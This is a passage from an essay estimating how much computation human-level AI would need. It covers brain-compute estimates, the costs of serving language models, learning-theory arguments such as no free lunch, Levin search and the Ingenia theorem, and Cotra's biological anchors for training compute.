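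Each neuron also combines its inputs, which determines whether it fires. With 10^11 neurons and between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe a neuron's electrical behaviour in detail. Carlsmith expects many specialists to consider that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the range too, partly because some of the processes involved are slow. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as some chemical ones, because they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

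Another method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10^9 calculations a second, assuming it only detects edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Newer neural networks predict the retina's output more accurately but use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would mean 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight, since nobody has shown that the retina's job requires such large networks. He also scaled up from image-recognition software to the visual cortex, using some inputs he called "very made-up", and his least favourable assumptions gave 3 × 10^17.

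Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in today's chips. The limit isn't strict, because the brain may work through processes very different from FLOPs, but Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

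He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. His central estimate is equivalent to about one H100 at peak speed, and his extreme estimate to about a million H100s, or two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives an even lower estimate. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

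Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and takes the low end of each range. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15 and that one operation per spike is enough. Under one theory, each branch of a neuron combines its inputs with little more than ANDs and ORs, which would take even less computation. His estimate is therefore at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 graphics card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

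Byrnes regards 10^14 as very conservative because software could do the same job as the neurons without imitating them. A laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes also cites emulators for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3 MHz processor. An emulator designed to copy the console perfectly struggled to run on a 3 GHz machine, a thousand times faster than the console, while less exact emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. He suggests that writing the brain's algorithm directly might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but admits he offers no justification for that number.

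Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. A commenter then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and in 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. The card holds only 24 gigabytes, but he kept his headline probabilities. Most memories are not in use at any moment, so a computer might keep them in slower storage. Jacob Cannell, another writer on the subject, thinks memory needs would raise the number of GPUs required for training to about 1,000.

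### A million dollars an hour

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start with 10^15 to 10^16 and multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than the units in artificial networks. Beniaguev and colleagues had needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to predict the output of one common type of neuron. They then multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second and, they argue, counting only the spikes is like measuring a file by counting its 1s, since the neuron has to compute whether to fire even when it stays silent.

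They assume that an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second and would rent for $2.50 an hour at scale. The lower estimate then costs

10^20 ÷ 10^15 × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

and the higher one $2.5 million. They summarise this as about $1 million an hour. Electricity alone would cost $100,000 an hour at the higher speed. To compete with well-paid people at $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

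Tim Dettmers, the chip sceptic of the last section, estimated the brain's computing power at 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015. He treated each neuron as a small image-recognition network, because its branches, the dendrites, can spike on their own before the cell body fires. He regarded the total as a lower bound because it left out proteins and genes, which also affect how a neuron processes signals. Most of the total came from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. Byrnes sees the cerebellum mainly as a workaround for how slowly neurons transmit signals, a problem that chips don't have. If he is right, a computer could omit most of the computation Dettmers counted.

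| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at peak | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | up to 10^14 | 0.1 | One operation per spike at a synapse |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 (main method: 10^13 to 10^17) | 1 (0.01 to 100) | 1 to 100 operations per spike |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^20 to 10^21 | 100,000 to 1 million | Complex neurons that compute 100 times a second |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10^21 | 1 million | Computation inside dendrites, mostly in the cerebellum |

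Other guesses fall between these or below them. In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, would not be surprised if people eventually found a way to run such an AI on a home computer from 1995.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

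Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10^20 differ by a factor of a million. The number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10, how often each synapse computes accounts for a factor of 100, and the complexity of the neuron accounts for a factor of 1,000. Better measurements could settle the number of synapses. The other two factors depend on how much of a neuron's activity a computer would have to copy, and neuroscientists don't yet know what most of that activity is for.

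The factor of 1,000 looks doubtful even on its own assumptions. Computation depends on the number of parameters, not the number of artificial neurons. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the network that imitated one neuron had hundreds of thousands of parameters. Their starting figure already includes about 10,000 synapses per neuron, each counted as one parameter, so the correction should be a factor in the tens. But Carlsmith notes that the same research could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, so a different way of counting brings back the high figure.

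A network that predicts a neuron's behaviour also shows only how many operations are enough, not how many are needed. The brain can be a poor guide to the minimum, as it is for chess. The AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that superhuman chess needs a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that a network of under 50 million parameters can do it, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

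Energy use is another reason to doubt the highest estimates. If the brain did the equivalent of 10^21 eight-bit operations a second, it would be working at the limit that Landauer's principle sets for such arithmetic. Yet a typical spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The best reply is that biology does some of its computation without arithmetic, because proteins simply react with each other, whereas a digital computer has to calculate the result.

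Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also concede that an AI might need far less computation than a brain. A machine that answers telephones doesn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and it can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. They give an 80 per cent chance that the requirement is between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. They are almost certain that if AI did become as cheap as human labour by 2043, lower requirements would be the reason.

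### What today's models need

Language models show how much computation one kind of general-purpose AI needs in practice. The 10^11-parameter model from the earlier example needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to generate 100 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads. That is about 2 per cent of both an H100's peak and Carlsmith's central estimate.

A single H100 could not serve one user at that speed, because it couldn't read the parameters fast enough. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the model occupies 200 gigabytes. The chips have to read all of it for every token, or 20 terabytes a second at 100 tokens a second. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. Serving one user therefore takes six chips, and their arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

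The solution is to serve many users at once. After reading a parameter, the chip can use it for everyone's next token. Six H100s take 10 milliseconds to read the whole model, long enough to do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens, so up to about 300 users can share each read before arithmetic becomes the limit. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the six cost $15 an hour, or 5 cents per user when 300 share them. If the chips did arithmetic at a more realistic tenth of their peak speed, the cost would be 50 cents per user.

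Long-running agents, which work through a task for hours on their own, benefit less from sharing. Each agent needs its own record of every token in its context, which the transformer rereads for each new token. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, the record takes 3.2 megabytes per token, or about 0.4 megabytes with a common space-saving design. With that design, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs 40 gigabytes. Once the model is loaded, six H100s have room for only seven such agents and can produce about 40 tokens a second for each. The hardware costs a little over $2 per agent-hour.

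These are costs for an efficient operator with a mid-sized model, and customers can pay much more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical case in which the first agent able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does so at a cost of $50,000. At $2 an hour, $50,000 would buy 25,000 agent-hours on the example model. A real bill that large would have to come from much larger models, many parallel attempts or the seller's profit.

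The world's chips could run a great many agents if each needs little computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimated upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents soon. If the stock of AI chips reaches 60 million H100-equivalents, each of those agents would have about 3 per cent of an H100, close to the 2 per cent in the example.

None of this proves that 2 per cent of a chip can do everything a person can. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that led its index of capabilities, and none met the standard it expects of employees. We cannot tell from the brain estimates whether closing the remaining gap would take more FLOP/s or better software.

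Byrnes makes one direct comparison, between the brain and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the same sort of work as GPT-3 and takes 0.3 seconds per thought. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that is 3 × 10^12 operations. He puts a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11, so the model appears ten times more efficient. The 6N rule gives about 10^12 for its 175 billion parameters, which cuts the advantage to a factor of three. Either factor could easily be wrong, because equating a thought with one pass through a network is loose, but the comparison gives no sign that brains do vastly more with each operation.

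The gaming-card claim also has some practical support. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Von Neumann's abilities are a much higher bar, but the finding shows how much capability developers can fit on a card of fixed size.

### How fast the price is falling

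In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a more than 700-fold drop in price.

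The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall would then come from shrinking profit margins rather than savings in computation.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the trend. Chip performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 out of the 13. The remaining factor of almost nine must come from smaller or better models, more efficient serving and lower margins.

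Other researchers have found very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that token prices for a given level of performance fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, and another of only 3.2 on a mathematics competition called AIME. The rate also depends heavily on the method used to estimate it. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits three kinds of trend line to the same data from a coding benchmark and gets halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, which imply yearly falls of about 30-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold. Prices are clearly falling, but forecasts that depend on the exact rate deserve suspicion.

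Meanwhile, the best available model has become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost rises 3- to 18-fold each year because leading models are larger and reason for longer before they answer. As existing abilities became cheaper to provide, developers spent much of the savings on adding new ones.

### What is left of the million-dollar estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate on the price of computation and a guess about how much of it a mind needs. Better chips have reduced the price. If performance per dollar has risen three- or fourfold since 2023, their estimate of $1 million an hour falls to roughly $300,000, which is still far above human wages.

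Roodman and Bye measured how quickly a level of performance gets cheaper after some model has reached it. A level that no model has reached has no starting price, so we can't estimate its current price by dividing by 13 for every year since the middle of 2023, which would give about $130 an hour.

For work that models can already do, the million-dollar figure is too high. An agent that costs a few dollars an hour is several hundred thousand times cheaper, mostly because it needs millions of times fewer operations than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. They considered needing fewer operations the most likely route to cheap AI. For abilities that models still lack, their figure could still be right, but it relies on the least likely end of Carlsmith's range.

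The figure of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the language model also leaves out learning, which the brain does all the time. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s includes it, because he counts learning a new task as one of the things a brain can do. The language model's parameters stay fixed as it runs, and it can use new information only while that information is in its context or in notes it can look up. Updating the parameters would take extra computation, and doing so separately for each user would lose much of the benefit of shared reads, because the users would no longer have the same parameters.

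Brains and language models also divide their computation between learning and working very differently. Byrnes observes that raising a baby to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. Training the example model takes about 9,500 times as much computation as running it for a year at 100 tokens a second. One proposed explanation is that a network as large as the brain ought to learn for millions of years, but people die long before that. Byrnes doubts that this accounts for most of the difference and has no explanation that satisfies him. If training a machine took only 20 times as much computation as a year of its work, any computer able to run it at human speed could also train it in about 20 years.

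## Does theory show that learning from nothing is infeasible?

Premise 1 requires a proof that no AI could become general-purpose from nothing in fewer than some number of operations. The most famous discouraging results about learning are the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, which people often cite as a reason to build a separate learner for each kind of problem. These theorems concern how well a learner can predict examples it hasn't seen, not how many operations it needs.

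### No free lunch

Suppose eight objects are each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees six of the labels and has to guess the other two. Four labellings fit what it has seen. Whatever it guesses, it gets both right in one, one right in two and neither right in the last, so it averages 50 per cent. A learner that found a pattern and then predicted the opposite would do equally well. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50 per cent on unseen examples across all yes-or-no problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved a different version, that for every learner there is a task on which it will probably do badly, although some other learner does it perfectly.

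To beat 50 per cent, a learner has to treat some of the four labellings as likelier than others. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias, and every successful learner has one suited to its world. A machine that assumed nothing could observe the world forever without getting better at predicting it, however fast its chips were. So if "no prior knowledge" excludes even a bias, X is infinite and premise 1 is true by definition, but the argument would then imply that babies can't learn from scratch either.

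A very general learner is still possible, because Wolpert's average covers every conceivable labelling and almost all of them are noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Of all strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) can be compressed by k bits. For k = 100, that is fewer than two strings in 10^30. Real data are far more compressible, as ordinary file compression shows.

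Labels can have structure too, and a classifier that beats chance can be used to compress them. Suppose a classifier predicts a million yes-or-no labels with 90 per cent accuracy. Someone who has the classifier can reconstruct every label from about 469,000 further bits instead of a million. If the classifier takes up less than the 531,000 bits saved, the labels were not random. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks this way to compress the labels of several tables of data and two standard image collections.

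They also tested whether a bias has to be tailored to its subject. They took tables of data about airline delays, clicks on adverts and other subjects, rearranged them into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure for the networks to use, but the networks still learned to predict the labels, and the researchers could prove that most of the networks' accuracy would carry over to new cases. They attribute this to a general bias in neural networks towards simple patterns. Untrained language models, with random parameters, already favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

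That last result means that even a network learning from scratch starts with a useful bias. The datasets people collect may be more orderly than the world at large, which would make this bias look more useful than it is in general. But a general-purpose AI would mostly work on problems that people care about, so it would benefit from the same selection.

### Trying every program

A learner that prefers short programs doesn't need an outrageous amount of data. One standard bound, which Goldblum and colleagues use, limits how much worse a program can do on new examples than on the n examples used to choose it:

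extra error ≤ √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

K is the program's length in bits and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For a program of a million bits, about 140 million examples keep the extra error below 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. That is a small number compared with the trillions of tokens used to train language models. However, the formula assumes that someone has already found the program.

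*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Leonid Levin's method for finding a solution by trying every possible program. The computer runs all the programs in parallel and gives each program of length l a fraction 2^−l of its time. It checks every output and stops when one is correct. If a program of l bits can produce and verify a solution in t steps, the whole search takes at most about 2^l × t steps.

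The factor 2^l makes this search infeasible for long programs. Colossus 2 can perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year, or roughly 2^94, so it could cover programs of up to 94 bits (less than twelve characters of text) if each ran for a single operation. All the AI chips in the world would raise the limit to about 99 bits. If hardware capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the limit would rise by 1.3 bits a year. If every program needed 10^15 operations, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for about a second of brain activity, Colossus 2 could cover only programs of up to 44 bits in a year. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, so reaching it by this method could take 10^2408 steps.

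Hutter notes that Levin search has nevertheless succeeded in practice "when handled with care". Its speed depends heavily on the programming language. If the designer adds an instruction that makes the solution ten bits shorter, the search becomes about a thousand times faster. But choosing that instruction requires some idea of what the solution looks like, so the designer is supplying prior knowledge.

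Levin's method also needs a quick way to recognise a right answer, which an agent acting in the world doesn't have. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, instead considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes how it would learn chess without knowing the rules. At first it would make illegal moves and lose immediately. It would then learn which moves are legal and how to put off defeat, and eventually it would win by luck or guess from symmetry that checkmating the opponent is good. Hutter expects that no other method with the same information could learn in fewer games. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly.

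AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. At every step, it runs all programs up to l bits long for up to t operations each and picks the best action among their outputs. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* puts the computation at about 2^l × t operations per step, plus a one-time search through proofs at the start. Colossus 2 would take about two seconds per step with 60-bit programs and 1,000 operations each, and a year per step with 94-bit programs and one operation each.

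Hutter also found a way to avoid multiplying by 2^l. His 2002 algorithm solves any well-defined problem in at most five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves it, plus some overheads. One overhead is a fixed number of operations, which doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, and 2 × 10^28 operations would not be enough for a proof of even 88 bits. He says that the method doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and "become general-purpose" is a very poorly specified problem.

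Each of these figures describes what a particular method requires, so none of them is a minimum for every method. Blind search does have a minimum. If exactly one of 2^l candidates is right, all are equally likely, and each test reveals only pass or fail, any method has to try about half of them on average. To do better, a learner has to get more information from each test than pass or fail.

### Why gradient descent gets further

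Suppose a lock has 94 switches and opens only when all of them are right. Finding the combination takes up to 2^94 attempts. If the lock also displays how many switches are right, 95 attempts are enough, because one can flip each switch in turn and see whether the number goes up.

Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, gets even more information from each attempt. The error changes smoothly with the parameters, so a single backward pass computes which way to move each one to reduce the error. The earlier example model has 10^11 parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Blind search through all the settings could take 2^(1.6 × 10^12) attempts, while training took 6 × 10^24 operations. A large network also has a great many settings that work about equally well, so training doesn't have to find a particular one.

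There is no guarantee that moving downhill will lead to a good setting. It normally fails on cryptographic hash functions, which are short programs that scramble their input so that changing one bit changes the output unpredictably. A nearly right guess scores no better than a completely wrong one, so there is no slope to follow. We know that gradient descent works on language, images and games because people have tried it.

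An agent that starts from nothing can also have no feedback to learn from until it succeeds by chance. Suppose it has to make 40 correct two-way choices before it gets any reward. If it chooses at random, it will need about 10^12 attempts to succeed once. A few recordings of people doing the task would remove the problem. This seems to me the best theoretical reason to expect learning from scratch to take a lot of computation, but it depends on the task. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests rewarding good moves during a game or starting with simpler games, and neither requires human examples. A program that plays against itself also starts with an easier task, since its first opponent is a beginner too.

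### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to prove that human-like AI is out of reach. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they claim that nobody could feasibly produce such a machine by learning from human data.

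They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K bits, such that

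Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

A has to behave in a human-like way slightly more often than it would by picking behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if one of two behaviours is right, n is 1,000 and d is 2, a success rate of 50.0001 per cent is enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

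Her other conditions are equally generous. The data contain no errors, she can use any existing or future learning method, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is infeasible even under these conditions, the real problem must be even harder.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts the labels perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases could hardly be further apart. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

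1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle in place of the human data.
3. Test the algorithm it produces on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the best result.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Every step is fast, so the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

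Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI that engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

### What NP-hard means

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^3. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method (P ≠ NP). The Ingenia theorem depends on a slightly stronger assumption, which also rules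 out fast methods that use random choices.

The two kinds of growth differ enormously. For n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^100 is more operations than all the world's AI chips could do in a year. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how NP-hardness came to be seen as enough reason to consider a problem intractable "in the general case".

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a particular instance, or even every instance that anyone cares about, may be easy. Theorem proving shows how large this difference can be. The same work cites a 1974 result by Fischer and Rabin that finding proofs in one basic theory of arithmetic on real numbers takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. That result holds whether or not P equals NP, yet people find proofs all the time, and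 AI systems now do too. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI already brings most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while leaving cryptographic codes unbroken. Most problems have plenty of structure that helps in solving them, but cryptographers try to design codes with none that an attacker can use.

NP-hardness also doesn't determine the size at which a problem becomes infeasible. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but at n = 10,000 it takes only 1,024 steps. The Ingenia theorem therefore gives no number of operations for situations as complicated as those people face, and premise 1 depends on such a number.

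A common way around NP-hardness is to accept an approximate answer, as delivery companies do when they use a route that is close to the shortest. The Ingenia theorem rules this out for the problem it covers, because it applies even when results need only be slightly better than chance. That makes it a stronger result than most. The big remaining question is whether learning from human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

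### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong by using the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast process can sample from. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, in which case step 2 does not hold and there is no contradiction.

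Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same because it uses no facts about people. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, but neural networks learned to do that in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A correct proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that makes "human-like" exact enough to reason about, and nobody has one. Human behaviour is also highly structured (for example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess), which excludes most of the distributions that the existing proof allows. Guerzhoy adds that any repaired proof would have to deal with inductive bias, because a learner with the right bias might succeed where a blind search would fail. He doesn't count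 this as an error in the existing proof, which covers learners with any bias.

He considers one possible way to repair the theorem. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to predict as the output of a hash function. But people who do long calculations normally write down the steps, and a learner could study those. A learner couldn't predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would conclude from this that it lacked intelligence. To repair the theorem, someone would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

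The reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. Guerzhoy does discuss a point they had stressed, that the proof covers only distributions that a fast process can generate. As he says, these still include hash functions and much else that no person would produce.

I think Guerzhoy is right about the central flaw. Language models also provide some direct evidence against the theorem's broader interpretation. Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to separate abilities such as language, yet language models correctly predict the next word in unseen text far more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that written text is a small and easy sample of human behaviour, and that the real test is how performance changes as situations get more complicated.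 Both points are fair, but neither follows from the proof. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable.

### What survives

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives the theorem a more modest reading, that under standard assumptions some functions a fast process can generate are unlearnable. Leslie Valiant had already made the general point in 1984, but it is still useful because it goes beyond no free lunch. Wolpert's learners fail because the labels they haven't seen are unrelated to the ones they have. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the learner can draw as many samples as it has time for, but it still can't reliably find out in a reasonable time whether a short, fast program explains all the data.

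This also exposes a gap in the reassuring answer to the no free lunch theorem. Goldblum and colleagues show that real data are compressible and that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. But the output of a hash function also has a very short description, and no known learner can find that description from examples. So the world has to be simple in a way that a feasible search can discover. Language and images evidently are, but nobody has proved whether the same is true of everything a general-purpose machine would have to learn without human help.

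The Ingenia theorem would fit premise 1 awkwardly even if it were sound. It concerns machines that copy human behaviour, but a machine could be good at a wide range of tasks without acting like a person. Dr Ingenia also has unlimited human data, so the theorem would rule out ordinary training too, and the sceptic would have no reason to single out learning from nothing.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also uses evolution to question arguments of this type. If physical processes on Earth produced human intelligence, and if producing it is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks the first is easier to believe. But evolution could have succeeded without either being true. Intractability describes how the required computation grows as problems get larger, while evolution had to succeed only once, at one fixed size. With hundreds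 of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, it could have performed an enormous amount of computation. Complexity theory gives no way to work out how much was needed.

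## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Several researchers have tried to count the computation that evolution used to produce general intelligence. The best-known count is in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train such software by comparing it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. For the evolution anchor, she added up the work of every nervous system from the first animals with neurons to modern humans:

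total = seconds × animals alive × FLOP/s per animal

The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the other two numbers, Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms that are extremely common. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she took 10^21. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s. The result is

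10^16 s × 10^21 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Worms account for most of the total because there have always been so many of them. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. But for nearly all of those 600 million years there were no people. Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other and thought that more research could easily improve the inputs.

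Premise 1 requires a minimum amount of computation, but 10^41 is at best an amount that was enough. Cotra treated it as close to an upper limit. She put the chance that 2020 methods would need more at about 10 per cent. She thought 25 per cent was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50 per cent.

### What a newborn inherits

Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation in one human upbringing. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. Over a billion seconds (about 32 years), that adds up to 10^24 FLOP. At the rate used in the evolution anchor, the world's nervous systems did that much computation every tenth of a second. Colossus 2 could do it in half an hour.

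The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17 because they start at different points. A newborn's brain already has an elaborate structure and a way of learning. Cotra suggests that babies may also have some built-in grasp of faces, language, physics and the fact that objects have edges. The evolution anchor includes the computation needed to produce all this. In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the blogger meanderingmoose concludes that evolution had done almost all the computation before the baby was born, and that a lifetime of learning adds only a little refinement.

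The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so evolution used more than 10^31 operations for each bit. An engineer who could write down the useful part of the genome would avoid nearly all of that computation. Training would then take 10^24 operations, if machines learned as efficiently as brains do.

Cotra doubted that one human lifetime's worth of computation would be enough to train transformative AI. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She therefore raised the lifetime anchor by a factor of 1,000, to 10^27 FLOP. She then raised it to 10^28, because companies could already afford smaller training runs and would presumably have built transformative AI if those were enough. Grok 4 supports her doubts about the original figure, since its training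 used as much computation as 500 human upbringings and it has not changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

### The anchors in between

Three of Cotra's other anchors start with a neural network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. To get the training computation, she multiplied

FLOP/s × horizon in seconds × number of examples

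The horizon is how long the network has to act before its performance can be measured. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning to manage a long project. Cotra was more uncertain about the horizon than about anything else in these estimates. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median for short horizons, 10^31 FLOP is enough for about 3 × 10^13 examples.

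The genome anchor uses a similar formula with a horizon of years, but gives the network only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Cotra was sceptical of it because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If genome length determined the cost, a network that could quickly learn new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried and failed to build one.

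| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 6 months |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 500 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 150,000 years |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 1.5 million years |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 5 billion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 5 trillion years |

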